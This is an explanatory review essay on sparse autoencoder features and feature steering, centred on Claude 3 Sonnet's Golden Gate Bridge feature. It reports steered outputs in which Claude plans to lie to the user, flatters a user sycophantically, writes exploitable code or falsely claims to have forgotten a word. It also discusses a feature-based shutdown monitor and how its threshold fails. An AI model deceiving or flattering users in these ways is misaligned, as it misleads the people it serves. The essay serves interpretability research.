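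Some of these misses may reflect an inaccurate label. Tian and colleagues point out that a test based on a description can't easily distinguish a feature that misses its concept from a description that is wrong. The brain sciences label looks too broad, because the feature's top examples are mostly people chatting about neuroscience books and courses, which have little in common with a research abstract. Other features also covered some of what it missed. One tended to fire near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. Anthropic concluded that several features may represent a broad topic together, but could not explain all the gaps this way.

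The bridge is a much more definite subject than brain science, so its feature may have better recall than the other three, but the autoencoder's size and design give some reason for doubt. Tian and colleagues found that recall fell as dictionaries grew to a million features, and this dictionary is 34 times larger. They also compared seven autoencoder designs. The plain ReLU design, which Templeton's team used, had the lowest recall on Gemma 2 2B and was among the worst on another small model. Absorption, which kept the "starts with S" feature from firing on "short", could also keep the bridge feature from firing on some text about the bridge, and nobody would notice this from the feature's examples.

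### The weak firings

The main objection to the label is that most of the feature's firings seem to be unrelated to the bridge. Robert Huben, who had co-written one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, raised it within two weeks of the feature's publication. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an essay on the blog *From AI to ZI*, Huben compared the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Huben estimated by eye from the team's chart that at least 90% of the firings, and perhaps 99%, were weak. Claude 3 Opus had rated the typical weak firing as irrelevant to the bridge.

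Estimates made by eye from a chart are rough, but the paper also reports that precision falls at low strengths. The uncertainty also affects the result for strong firings. If the team drew its 1,000 firings at random, about 100 of them would be strong under a 90/10 split, but only about ten under a 99/1 split.

Huben also objected to how the team displayed its examples. The team divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled firings from each one. A reader of this display gives the top half of the range as much attention as the bottom half, even if only one firing in a hundred falls in the top half. Huben suggested printing each interval's share of the firings beside it, which would be easy and worthwhile.

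Templeton and colleagues had discussed the weak firings in the paper itself and offered several possible explanations:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that the bridge is present.
- The feature may fire strongly for the bridge and weakly for related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The autoencoder may be unable to separate the feature cleanly from others.
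- Other features may interfere, because their directions are not quite at right angles to this one.
- The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mostly at low strengths.

Anthropic's chart helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. If weak firings were cautious guesses or responses to related things, most of them should score 1 or 2. If the typical one scores 0, as Huben read the chart, then interference, a flawed autoencoder or a wrong label is a better explanation. But Claude 3 Opus could also have given some firings a 0 because it missed a faint connection. For example, the team found that the transit infrastructure feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A strict judge might call that irrelevant, although a hole that something passes through is clearly related to a tunnel.

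### How much the weak firings matter

The team argued that very weak activations aren't especially meaningful and that the strongest ones affect the model most. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero could improve precision without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

An invented example shows how far this defence goes. Suppose that 90% of the firings have 5% of the maximum strength, and the other 10% have 60%. The average strength is then

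$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.045 + 0.06 = 0.105$$

and the strong tenth supplies 0.06 of that, or 57%. This is the same weighting that the OpenAI team used for its curve detector. A minority of the firings can therefore provide most of the feature's output.

The answer changes a lot if Huben's other figure is right:

| Weak and strong firings | Strong firings' share of total activation | Strong firings' share of total squared activation |
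|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 57% | 94% |
| 99% and 1% | 11% | 59% |

With a 99/1 split, nearly nine tenths of the feature's total output would come from activations that mostly have nothing to do with the bridge. The defence could still hold, because weak activations may have little effect on later layers, but that would need to be tested. An experimenter could set only the weak activations to zero while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become.

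The finding about the copy is weaker evidence than it seems. The autoencoder's error is a squared distance, so removing a firing of strength $a$ typically adds about $a^2$ to it, which gives large activations much more weight. In the 90/10 case, removing every weak firing would discard 43% of the total activation but only 6% of the sum of squared activations (last column of the table). We would therefore expect only a small increase in the error, whether or not the model uses the weak firings.

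### An alarm and a description

Someone using the feature to detect mentions of the bridge could ignore weak firings. This would remove most of the false positives, along with any weak firings that were correct, but mentions on which the feature never fired would still be missed at any threshold.

Missing a few mentions of a bridge does no harm, but Huben was concerned about using features to detect more serious problems. One of the team's other features responds to errors in code, and Huben considered a safety rule that would shut a model down if that feature fired too often. A low threshold would shut the model down needlessly, while a high one would let some errors through. To choose a threshold, a builder would need to know both precision and recall at each one, but the paper reported only precision.

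Huben proposed an easy first test, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and record the feature's activation each time. The test should count a hit if the feature fires anywhere in the phrase, since the model processes text from left to right and can't use the later words when it processes "Golden". The test would miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it, so it would measure recall only on the easiest cases. Even so, a low score would show that the feature often fails to fire when the text names the bridge. Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, Anthropic is the obvious candidate to run the test.

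The weak firings cause a different problem for a researcher who uses labels to describe what the model is processing. In this dictionary, up to about 300 features are active on an average token. If all had a 90/10 split, about 270 would be firing weakly, and labels based on their top examples could be badly wrong. Listing only strong firings would be much more reliable, but might leave many tokens with no labels. Huben asked Anthropic to report how often any feature exceeds half of its maximum, which would show how much of the model's activity the labels can describe.

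A more accurate label for the bridge feature would be "the Golden Gate Bridge when strongly active, and a mixture of landmarks, bridges and unrelated text when weakly active". This label would have prevented most of the disagreement.

### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

The other landmarks that the bridge feature fires weakly on also have their own features. Templeton and colleagues measured how close other features' directions were to the bridge feature's, using the cosine of the angle between them. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites, were among the closest. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were farther away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. Interference from the closest features could cause some of the bridge feature's weak firings.

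A larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. The smallest dictionary had a single San Francisco feature, which became two in the dictionary with 4 million features and eleven in the one with 34 million. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. In the July notes, Chris Olah pointed out that Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so a dictionary would have to be at least a hundred times larger to include them.

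The autoencoder's copy can still include a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. In the smallest dictionary, the tourist attractions feature fires for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that feature and the San Francisco feature could probably identify the bridge reasonably well together.

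Huben argued that the dictionaries don't find the same features consistently. The team listed 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary, and Huben found related features for only seven of them in the list from the largest. The comparison is weak because both lists were selected examples, so the other 15 may well have counterparts that the team didn't list.

### Whether any dictionary is the right one

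Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. If a large enough autoencoder found such a set, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" could be a basic part of the model.

To test for completeness, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the copy improved. Most of this work used eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they treated a feature with direction $d_i$ in the larger dictionary as new if it had no close match among the directions $d'_j$ in the smaller one:

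$$\max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert} < 0.7$$

When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) were new by this rule. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve the copy. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where that feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information as well as dividing it more coarsely, which fits what Templeton's team saw with earthquakes.

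The other features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary, and adding them tended to make the copy worse because it then counted the same information twice. Some were narrower versions of one old feature, like the eleven San Francisco features. Others resembled several old features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the combined features even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

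To test whether the features could be divided, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of an average of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The parts generally made sense. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked out the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

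This is good evidence that many features share parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% might include whatever is specific to Einstein. The parts also come from a dictionary whose size the researchers chose, so there is no more reason to consider them basic than the features. Leask and colleagues accept that they haven't found canonical units or shown which dictionary size to use, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two small models, and none of their dictionaries had close to 34 million features.

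The Golden Gate Bridge feature depends partly on Claude 3 Sonnet and partly on the dictionary. Its responses to photographs and to text in six languages are hard to explain unless the model itself represents the bridge consistently. But the dictionary's size helps determine whether the bridge has its own feature and how much that feature covers. If a larger dictionary divided the bridge into features as this one divided San Francisco, it would have several for different kinds of passages about the bridge, and perhaps none that fired on all of them.

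## What amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature does

If the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge, amplifying it should also make the model talk about the bridge.

### Clamping, step by step

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the same method and set it out in full. At the autoencoder's layer, the following happens for every token:

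1. The encoder reads the model's activations $x$ and computes the activation of every feature.
2. The decoder builds its copy $\hat{x}$, and the experimenter stores the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. The experimenter replaces the chosen feature's activation $f_i(x)$ with a fixed value $c$ and leaves the other features alone.
4. The decoder builds a new copy from the edited list.
5. The experimenter adds $e$ back and passes the result to the next layer.

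Only one term in the decoder's sum has changed, so the whole procedure adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the original activations, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. A simpler method, called addition, leaves out the subtraction and adds $c\,d_i$ to the activations at every token.

Anthropic expresses $c$ as a multiple of $m$, the feature's strongest activation on a large sample of text. Clamping at $10m$ adds $10m$ to the feature's activation where it was zero and $9m$ where it was already $m$. The increase is therefore nearly the same on every token, whether the text is about San Francisco or cake recipes.

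Templeton and colleagues found that Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. Gentler settings had milder effects. When they set the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version, Golden Gate Claude, online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished the steering from role-play and further training, and called it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The announcement didn't include the steering strength used in the public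 version or how often the model mentioned the bridge.

### What a strong push can establish

Amplifying a direction unrelated to the bridge would be very unlikely to make Claude write about tolls and fog, so the demonstration is good evidence that Claude's later layers use this direction as a representation of the bridge.

But ten times the maximum is far above any activation in the sampled text. A strong push along a direction can produce a theme even if the model rarely uses the direction that way. At ordinary strengths, the feature might contribute little to what Claude writes about the bridge, and other features might account for most of it. The demonstration also doesn't test the weak activations that Huben objected to, since a tiny activation may have a different effect from a huge one.

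Clamping is also less precise than the word "surgical" suggests. It changes one number in the autoencoder's list, but the model's later layers take the activations as input, and feature directions overlap there. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that a push of size $\alpha$ along one feature's direction also moves the activations by $\alpha \cos\theta$ along any other direction at an angle $\theta$ to it. If a neighbouring feature had a cosine of 0.3 with the bridge feature, a push of $10m$ would move the activations by $3m$ along the neighbour's direction. The bridge feature's closest neighbours include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, so some of Golden Gate Claude's behaviour may have come from a broader San Francisco theme.

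An experimenter could test what the feature normally does by ablating it just before the model names the bridge and measuring how much less likely the name becomes. Varying the activation between zero and its usual maximum would show whether the effect appears at natural strengths.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

One successful feature doesn't show how well the method works in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of steering Google's Gemma 2 models, using two layers from the 2-billion-parameter version and two from the 9-billion-parameter version. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with automatically written labels.

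For every concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it included the concept ($a$), whether it followed the instruction ($b$) and whether it was fluent ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. The researchers chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

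| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of answers did all three things. With prompting, at least 45% did.

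The difference in means is the average activation on text that contains the concept minus the average on text that doesn't. It needs no autoencoder, yet it steered better than the features did. Since other directions can produce the same theme, steering well doesn't show that a feature's direction is the one the model uses for the concept.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the low score comes from Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract patterns. When they instead chose the feature that best recognized each concept in labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

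The scoring also penalises the kind of behaviour that made Golden Gate Claude popular. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered with a "China" feature was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, and so zero overall. This standard is reasonable for a tool that has to remain useful, but a demonstration can succeed without meeting it.

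### An Eiffel Tower version of the demonstration

A closer imitation of Golden Gate Claude, published in November 2025, amplified an Eiffel Tower feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The feature was number 21576 in layer 15, about halfway through the model. The examples that activated it most strongly clearly referred to the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

Finding a workable strength was difficult, because the right value depended on the question:

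| Strength added | "Who are you?" | Ideas for starting a business |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The model claims to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the tower |

At strengths above 20, the model almost always produced gibberish. A systematic search found that the best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activations, or roughly twice the feature's maximum. The tower didn't appear in the answers when the strength was well below that, and the model repeated the letter "E" when it was well above.

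At the best steering strength, the model answered 400 instructions, and another language model scored the answers as in AxBench. They averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall average was only 0.44, so at least 56% of the answers got a zero on one or more of the three. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

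Clamping produced more mentions of the Eiffel Tower than addition did here, with no loss of fluency. Penalizing repeated words and making the model's word choices less random improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, was only marginally better than steering one.

Wu and colleagues had found the opposite, with clamping scoring 0.088 in their tests and addition scoring 0.165. They used different models and concepts, but their clamping formula may also matter. As printed, the formula subtracts the encoder's raw reading, before the step that turns low and negative readings into zero. An inactive feature can have a strongly negative raw reading, and subtracting it would give the model a large push even at a low setting. If their code follows the printed formula, this could explain why they found that low clamping strengths affected the model much as high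 ones did.

### Why ten times the maximum didn't break Claude

Anthropic amplified features to five to ten times their maximum activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that would be about 24 to 48, well into the range that produced gibberish. The results differ possibly because a feature's maximum is a poor unit for comparing models.

Transformers rescale their activations before each layer processes them, so the size of a push matters only relative to the activations already there. Suppose the push is $p$ times as long as the original activations and at right angles to them. After rescaling, the original part has shrunk to $1/\sqrt{1+p^2}$ of its normal size:

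| Length of the push, relative to the original | Original part after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3.2 | 30% |

In layer 15 of Llama, activations have a typical length of about 15. A push of ten times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum would be 3.2 times that length and would drown out most of what the model was processing. But if the bridge feature's maximum was only a twentieth of the typical length in Claude, ten times the maximum would be half the typical length, the same relative size as the push that worked in Llama. To test this explanation, we would need the typical length of Claude's activations in the layer containing the bridge feature.

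Claude may also tolerate steering better because it is larger, or because its 34-million-feature dictionary provided a cleaner direction. The Gemma results give little support to size alone as the explanation. Steering by adding features scored about the same in the larger model as in the smaller one, although clamping them worked better in the larger model.

Even for Claude, ten times the maximum was probably beyond the safe range. In later tests of 29 features, many of them related to social bias, Anthropic found no significant loss of general ability at steering factors between −5 and 5. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that abilities would also stay intact if steering a feature barely changed the model's behaviour.

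### Coffee, coffins and tennis

That paper reports an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic results held up. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialist terms such as "ristretto". At a strength of 2, it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. At −2, it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. (These strengths multiply the feature's direction, not its maximum activation, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.)

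The coffin problem involves a different feature, number 30028 in layer 29. Its automatically generated label is "references to coffee", but it fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it with a strength of −20, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" likewise fired on "morsel" and "morals".

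These are failures of the label more than of the feature. "The letters *coff*" is a clear description, and the steering test supported it. Steering was useful here because it helped expose a bad label. The example still undermines the hope that features will correspond to human concepts, because a fragment of spelling isn't the concept of coffee.

Context also affected whether a feature fired. A layer-18 feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fired after phrases such as "cup of", even when the cup contained poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Across all layers, more than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had the same label but fired on different words and changed the output in different ways, so a user couldn't choose between them by label.

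Other features responded unpredictably to changes in strength:

| Feature's label | Strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Favourite sport becomes tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Favourite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Hot tea comes first, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | Hot tea comes first, and the grammar starts to break down |
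| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and often did little in late layers.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate problems and don't report how common such problems are. They also generated each output with the same random seed and some randomness in the choice of words. A slight disturbance could turn baseball into soccer by chance, so the appearance of soccer before tennis may mean nothing. Repeating each prompt many times and comparing the results with pushes in random directions would settle that. The mismatched labels are firmer evidence, because the features' activations and their effects on the output both contradict the labels.

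### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that much of the poor steering results from the usual practice of choosing features by their top examples. These examples show what a feature detects, but a feature that detects a concept may do little to make the model produce it. Arad and colleagues call features that detect concepts input features and those that promote particular words output features.

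One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair", though "hair" wasn't among the words it fired on most strongly. Amplifying it by the right amount led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To find output features, the researchers first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens it favours most. They then amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

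$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked favoured token, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the same prompt without steering. It needs no label and only one run of the steered model.

The researchers applied this to the AxBench concepts in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, keeping features with an output score of at least 0.1:

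| Layer | Features in AxBench | Repeat without filtering | Repeat with filtering | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is true only relative to the original AxBench scores. When they repeated the test without filtering, they already got higher scores than the original, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model's judgments vary. Compared with that repeat, filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 but only 21% in layer 31.

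The filter also makes the test easier. The scores for prompting and the other methods cover the full list of concepts, while the filtered score covers only those whose features passed. In a random sample from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature was removed. The argument that detecting a concept is different from producing it is convincing, but the results don't show that features can steer towards any concept a user chooses.

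The output score may also miss useful features. In this study, middle layers scored low on both detection and output. Yet the bridge feature came from Claude's middle layer, and the coffee experiments also worked best there. A middle-layer feature can probably change the topic through its effect on later layers, without directly making any particular word more likely.

Later work suggests that better labels help at least as much. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in the same Gemma model to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They required a feature to do well on both precision and recall, applied an output-score filter, and chose a strength for each feature separately. For several websites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest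 difference. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Steering doesn't show how the model normally uses a feature's direction, so *Steering LLMs?* goes too far in treating successful steering as confirmation of the feature's true label. The paper's description of steering as "controlled damage" is more convincing.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. It recommends adding related features that have split off from the same concept. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, by contrast, extra features helped very little, so the benefit probably depends on whether the added features contribute anything new.

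### How typical the demonstration was

Amplifying other features can also make a model bring up an irrelevant topic, and this happens in other companies' models too. Among the examples that Jørgensen and Hansen picked at random, a "dinosaur" feature made Google's Gemma suggest dinosaur-themed names for a channel about applying to graduate school. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, Gemma translated "good evening" into French correctly and then warned about excessive drinking.

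Amplifying the bridge feature probably worked much better than amplifying a typical feature. Templeton and colleagues had picked it partly because its meaning seemed simple, and a bridge is easy to notice in an answer. In AxBench, where features were chosen by their automatic labels, most attempts failed on at least one of the three criteria.

Even carefully selected features vary a lot in their effect when amplified. Khan and colleagues chose features linked to refusing harmful requests, discarded those with little effect on the output, and looked for the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, 88 of 100 features reached that target, at strengths from 2 to 10. In a late layer of the larger model, only 54 of 100 did. The researchers also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as incoherent or otherwise broken.

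Features with many close neighbours tended to need less amplification, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 between crowding and the strength required. Khan and colleagues suggest that amplifying a feature also amplifies its neighbours, which help produce the behaviour. If that is right, the easiest features to steer may be among the least precise, and neighbouring features could partly explain a dramatic result like Golden Gate Claude. They didn't measure side effects, so this remains a hypothesis.

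No one has published a test that amplifies a random sample of Claude 3 Sonnet's features as strongly as the Golden Gate Bridge feature was amplified, so nobody can say how many of the dictionary's millions of features would have made as good a demonstration.

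## Features labelled deception, bias and reasoning

The labels that drew the most attention in Claude 3 Sonnet are much harder to check than a label for a bridge, because no rule determines when a text is deceptive, and a passage can discuss lying without containing a lie. A feature labelled "deception" might fire when Claude reads about somebody else's deception, when it writes lines for a dishonest character, or when it is misleading the user. To be a lie detector, the feature would have to reliably track the last of these.

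### Deception, flattery and hatred

Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns", and biding time or hiding strength. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when a system that has behaved well turns on its makers. The treacherous-turn feature's top examples are more ordinary: a company that changes its plans once a takeover is complete, a website that adds advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The examples for biding time include people waiting for revenge and an army still too weak to fight.

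These passages support the labels as names for topics. They say little about Claude's own conduct, especially as the autoencoder's training text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The team therefore also clamped some of the features and printed the results:

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 | Planned, in its working notes, to lie to the user |
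| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers could exploit |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | Revealed a word that it would otherwise claim to have forgotten |

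Like the bridge demonstration, these are selected examples with features set to unnaturally high strengths. Templeton and colleagues point out that the hateful output doesn't mean Claude would write such things in normal operation.

The last row comes closest to a test of real deception. A user asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind can't do, and Claude said it had. The team noticed that a feature whose top examples describe people who feel torn was active just before that answer. When they clamped the feature, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Claude therefore had the correct information available, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its usual answer.

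This result doesn't show that the feature had detected Claude's discomfort about lying. Showing that would require the feature to be active before false answers and inactive before true ones, over many prompts. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a true answer, so the experiment doesn't single out internal conflict as the cause of the false one.

Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of these features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Any model trained on novels and news reports will have learned about betrayal. When they asked Claude about itself, features for consciousness, destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts became active. But a feature for emotions might be active because Claude is explaining that it has none. They also say they haven't shown that any of the features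 are useful for safety.

In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben matched only seven of 22 safety-related features to counterparts in the largest dictionary, and did so by reading their descriptions. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Huben paired "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a feature for people who trick or deceive others. At least two of the 15 misses look wrong. Huben found no counterpart for betrayal and double-crossing, or for phishing attacks, but elsewhere in *Scaling Monosemanticity* Templeton and colleagues show features for treacherous turns and scam emails from that dictionary. Comparing the features' directions, as Leask and colleagues did for GPT-2, would give a much better count.

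### Steering social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, used benchmark scores instead of single printed examples. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. They tried steering factors from −20 to 20 but looked for changes in bias only between −5 and 5, where the model stayed capable.

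They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine kinds of social group. They also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The table shows what happened as they raised each feature from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Expected effect | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score changed, but upwards, by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
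| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50 points | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6 points |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers fell by 47 points, anti-immigration answers by about 25 | |
| A feature specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers rose by only 3.9 points | |

The "gender bias awareness" feature fires on text about the share of women in different professions. Its automatic label describes that topic but doesn't show which way the feature will push an answer. In an earlier demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Claude favoured female pronouns and discussed the profession's history. Even without steering, three of the first four completions printed in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) use "she" for the nurse. The word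 "gender" in the label is accurate, but "awareness" suggests that the feature reduces bias, which the benchmark contradicts.

The effects on other subjects are harder to interpret. People who oppose abortion often favour limits on immigration too, and a model trained on their writing may well learn the two positions together. The label could then correctly describe what makes the feature fire, even though amplifying the feature also shifts the model's answers on other political subjects. Anthropic found some support for this explanation in a small experiment, where prompting affected answers on other subjects about as much as steering did. The explanation doesn't account for why the immigration feature hardly affected answers about immigration.

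Two features did better. Amplifying "multiple perspectives and balance" cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, and amplifying "neutrality and impartiality" also tended to lower scores in all nine categories. But the researchers studied only 29 of the millions of features, and they estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how much these scores change regardless of what a direction represents.

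### Reasoning features chosen by ten words

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and it is full of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) used such words to look for features that carry out the reasoning. They used an autoencoder with 65,536 features to study a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

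The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's working on a set of problems with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. From the words that were much more common in the working, they picked ten. They then gave each feature $i$ a score:

$$\frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(\bar{R})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar{R})}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before any of the ten words to three tokens after, and $\mu_i(\bar{R})$ is its average activation everywhere else. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally around all ten words and 0 if it responds around only one. This factor penalizes a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects hesitant words in general.

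The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. These features fire around expressions of doubt, which is unsurprising because the score had selected them for it. Two other experiments provide stronger evidence.

In one, Galichin and colleagues steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers tested the best nine, and one that shortened the working, on two more benchmarks. These are some of the results:

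| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length of working on AIME (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12,800 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |

The gains are less impressive than they look. Amplifying the best of the ten features raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is four more correct answers out of 30. The researchers also chose nine of the ten features for their accuracy on MATH-500, which inflates the results on that benchmark. And the feature with the largest gain on AIME slightly shortened the model's reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that amplifying these features helps by making the model reason for longer.

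In the other experiment, the researchers looked for the 46 features in dictionaries trained on different combinations of model and text. None had a close match when either the original Llama or the reasoning model processed ordinary text. With reasoning text, 4% had a close match in the original model and 51–60% in the reasoning model. This counts against the simplest objection, that the features only detect words such as "wait" and "perhaps", because the original model processed those words too and a pure word detector should have appeared there as well. But training on reasoning also changes what normally follows "wait", so a feature that represents the word and its likely continuation could be new to the reasoning model without representing any logical step.

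### Inserting words and rewriting arguments

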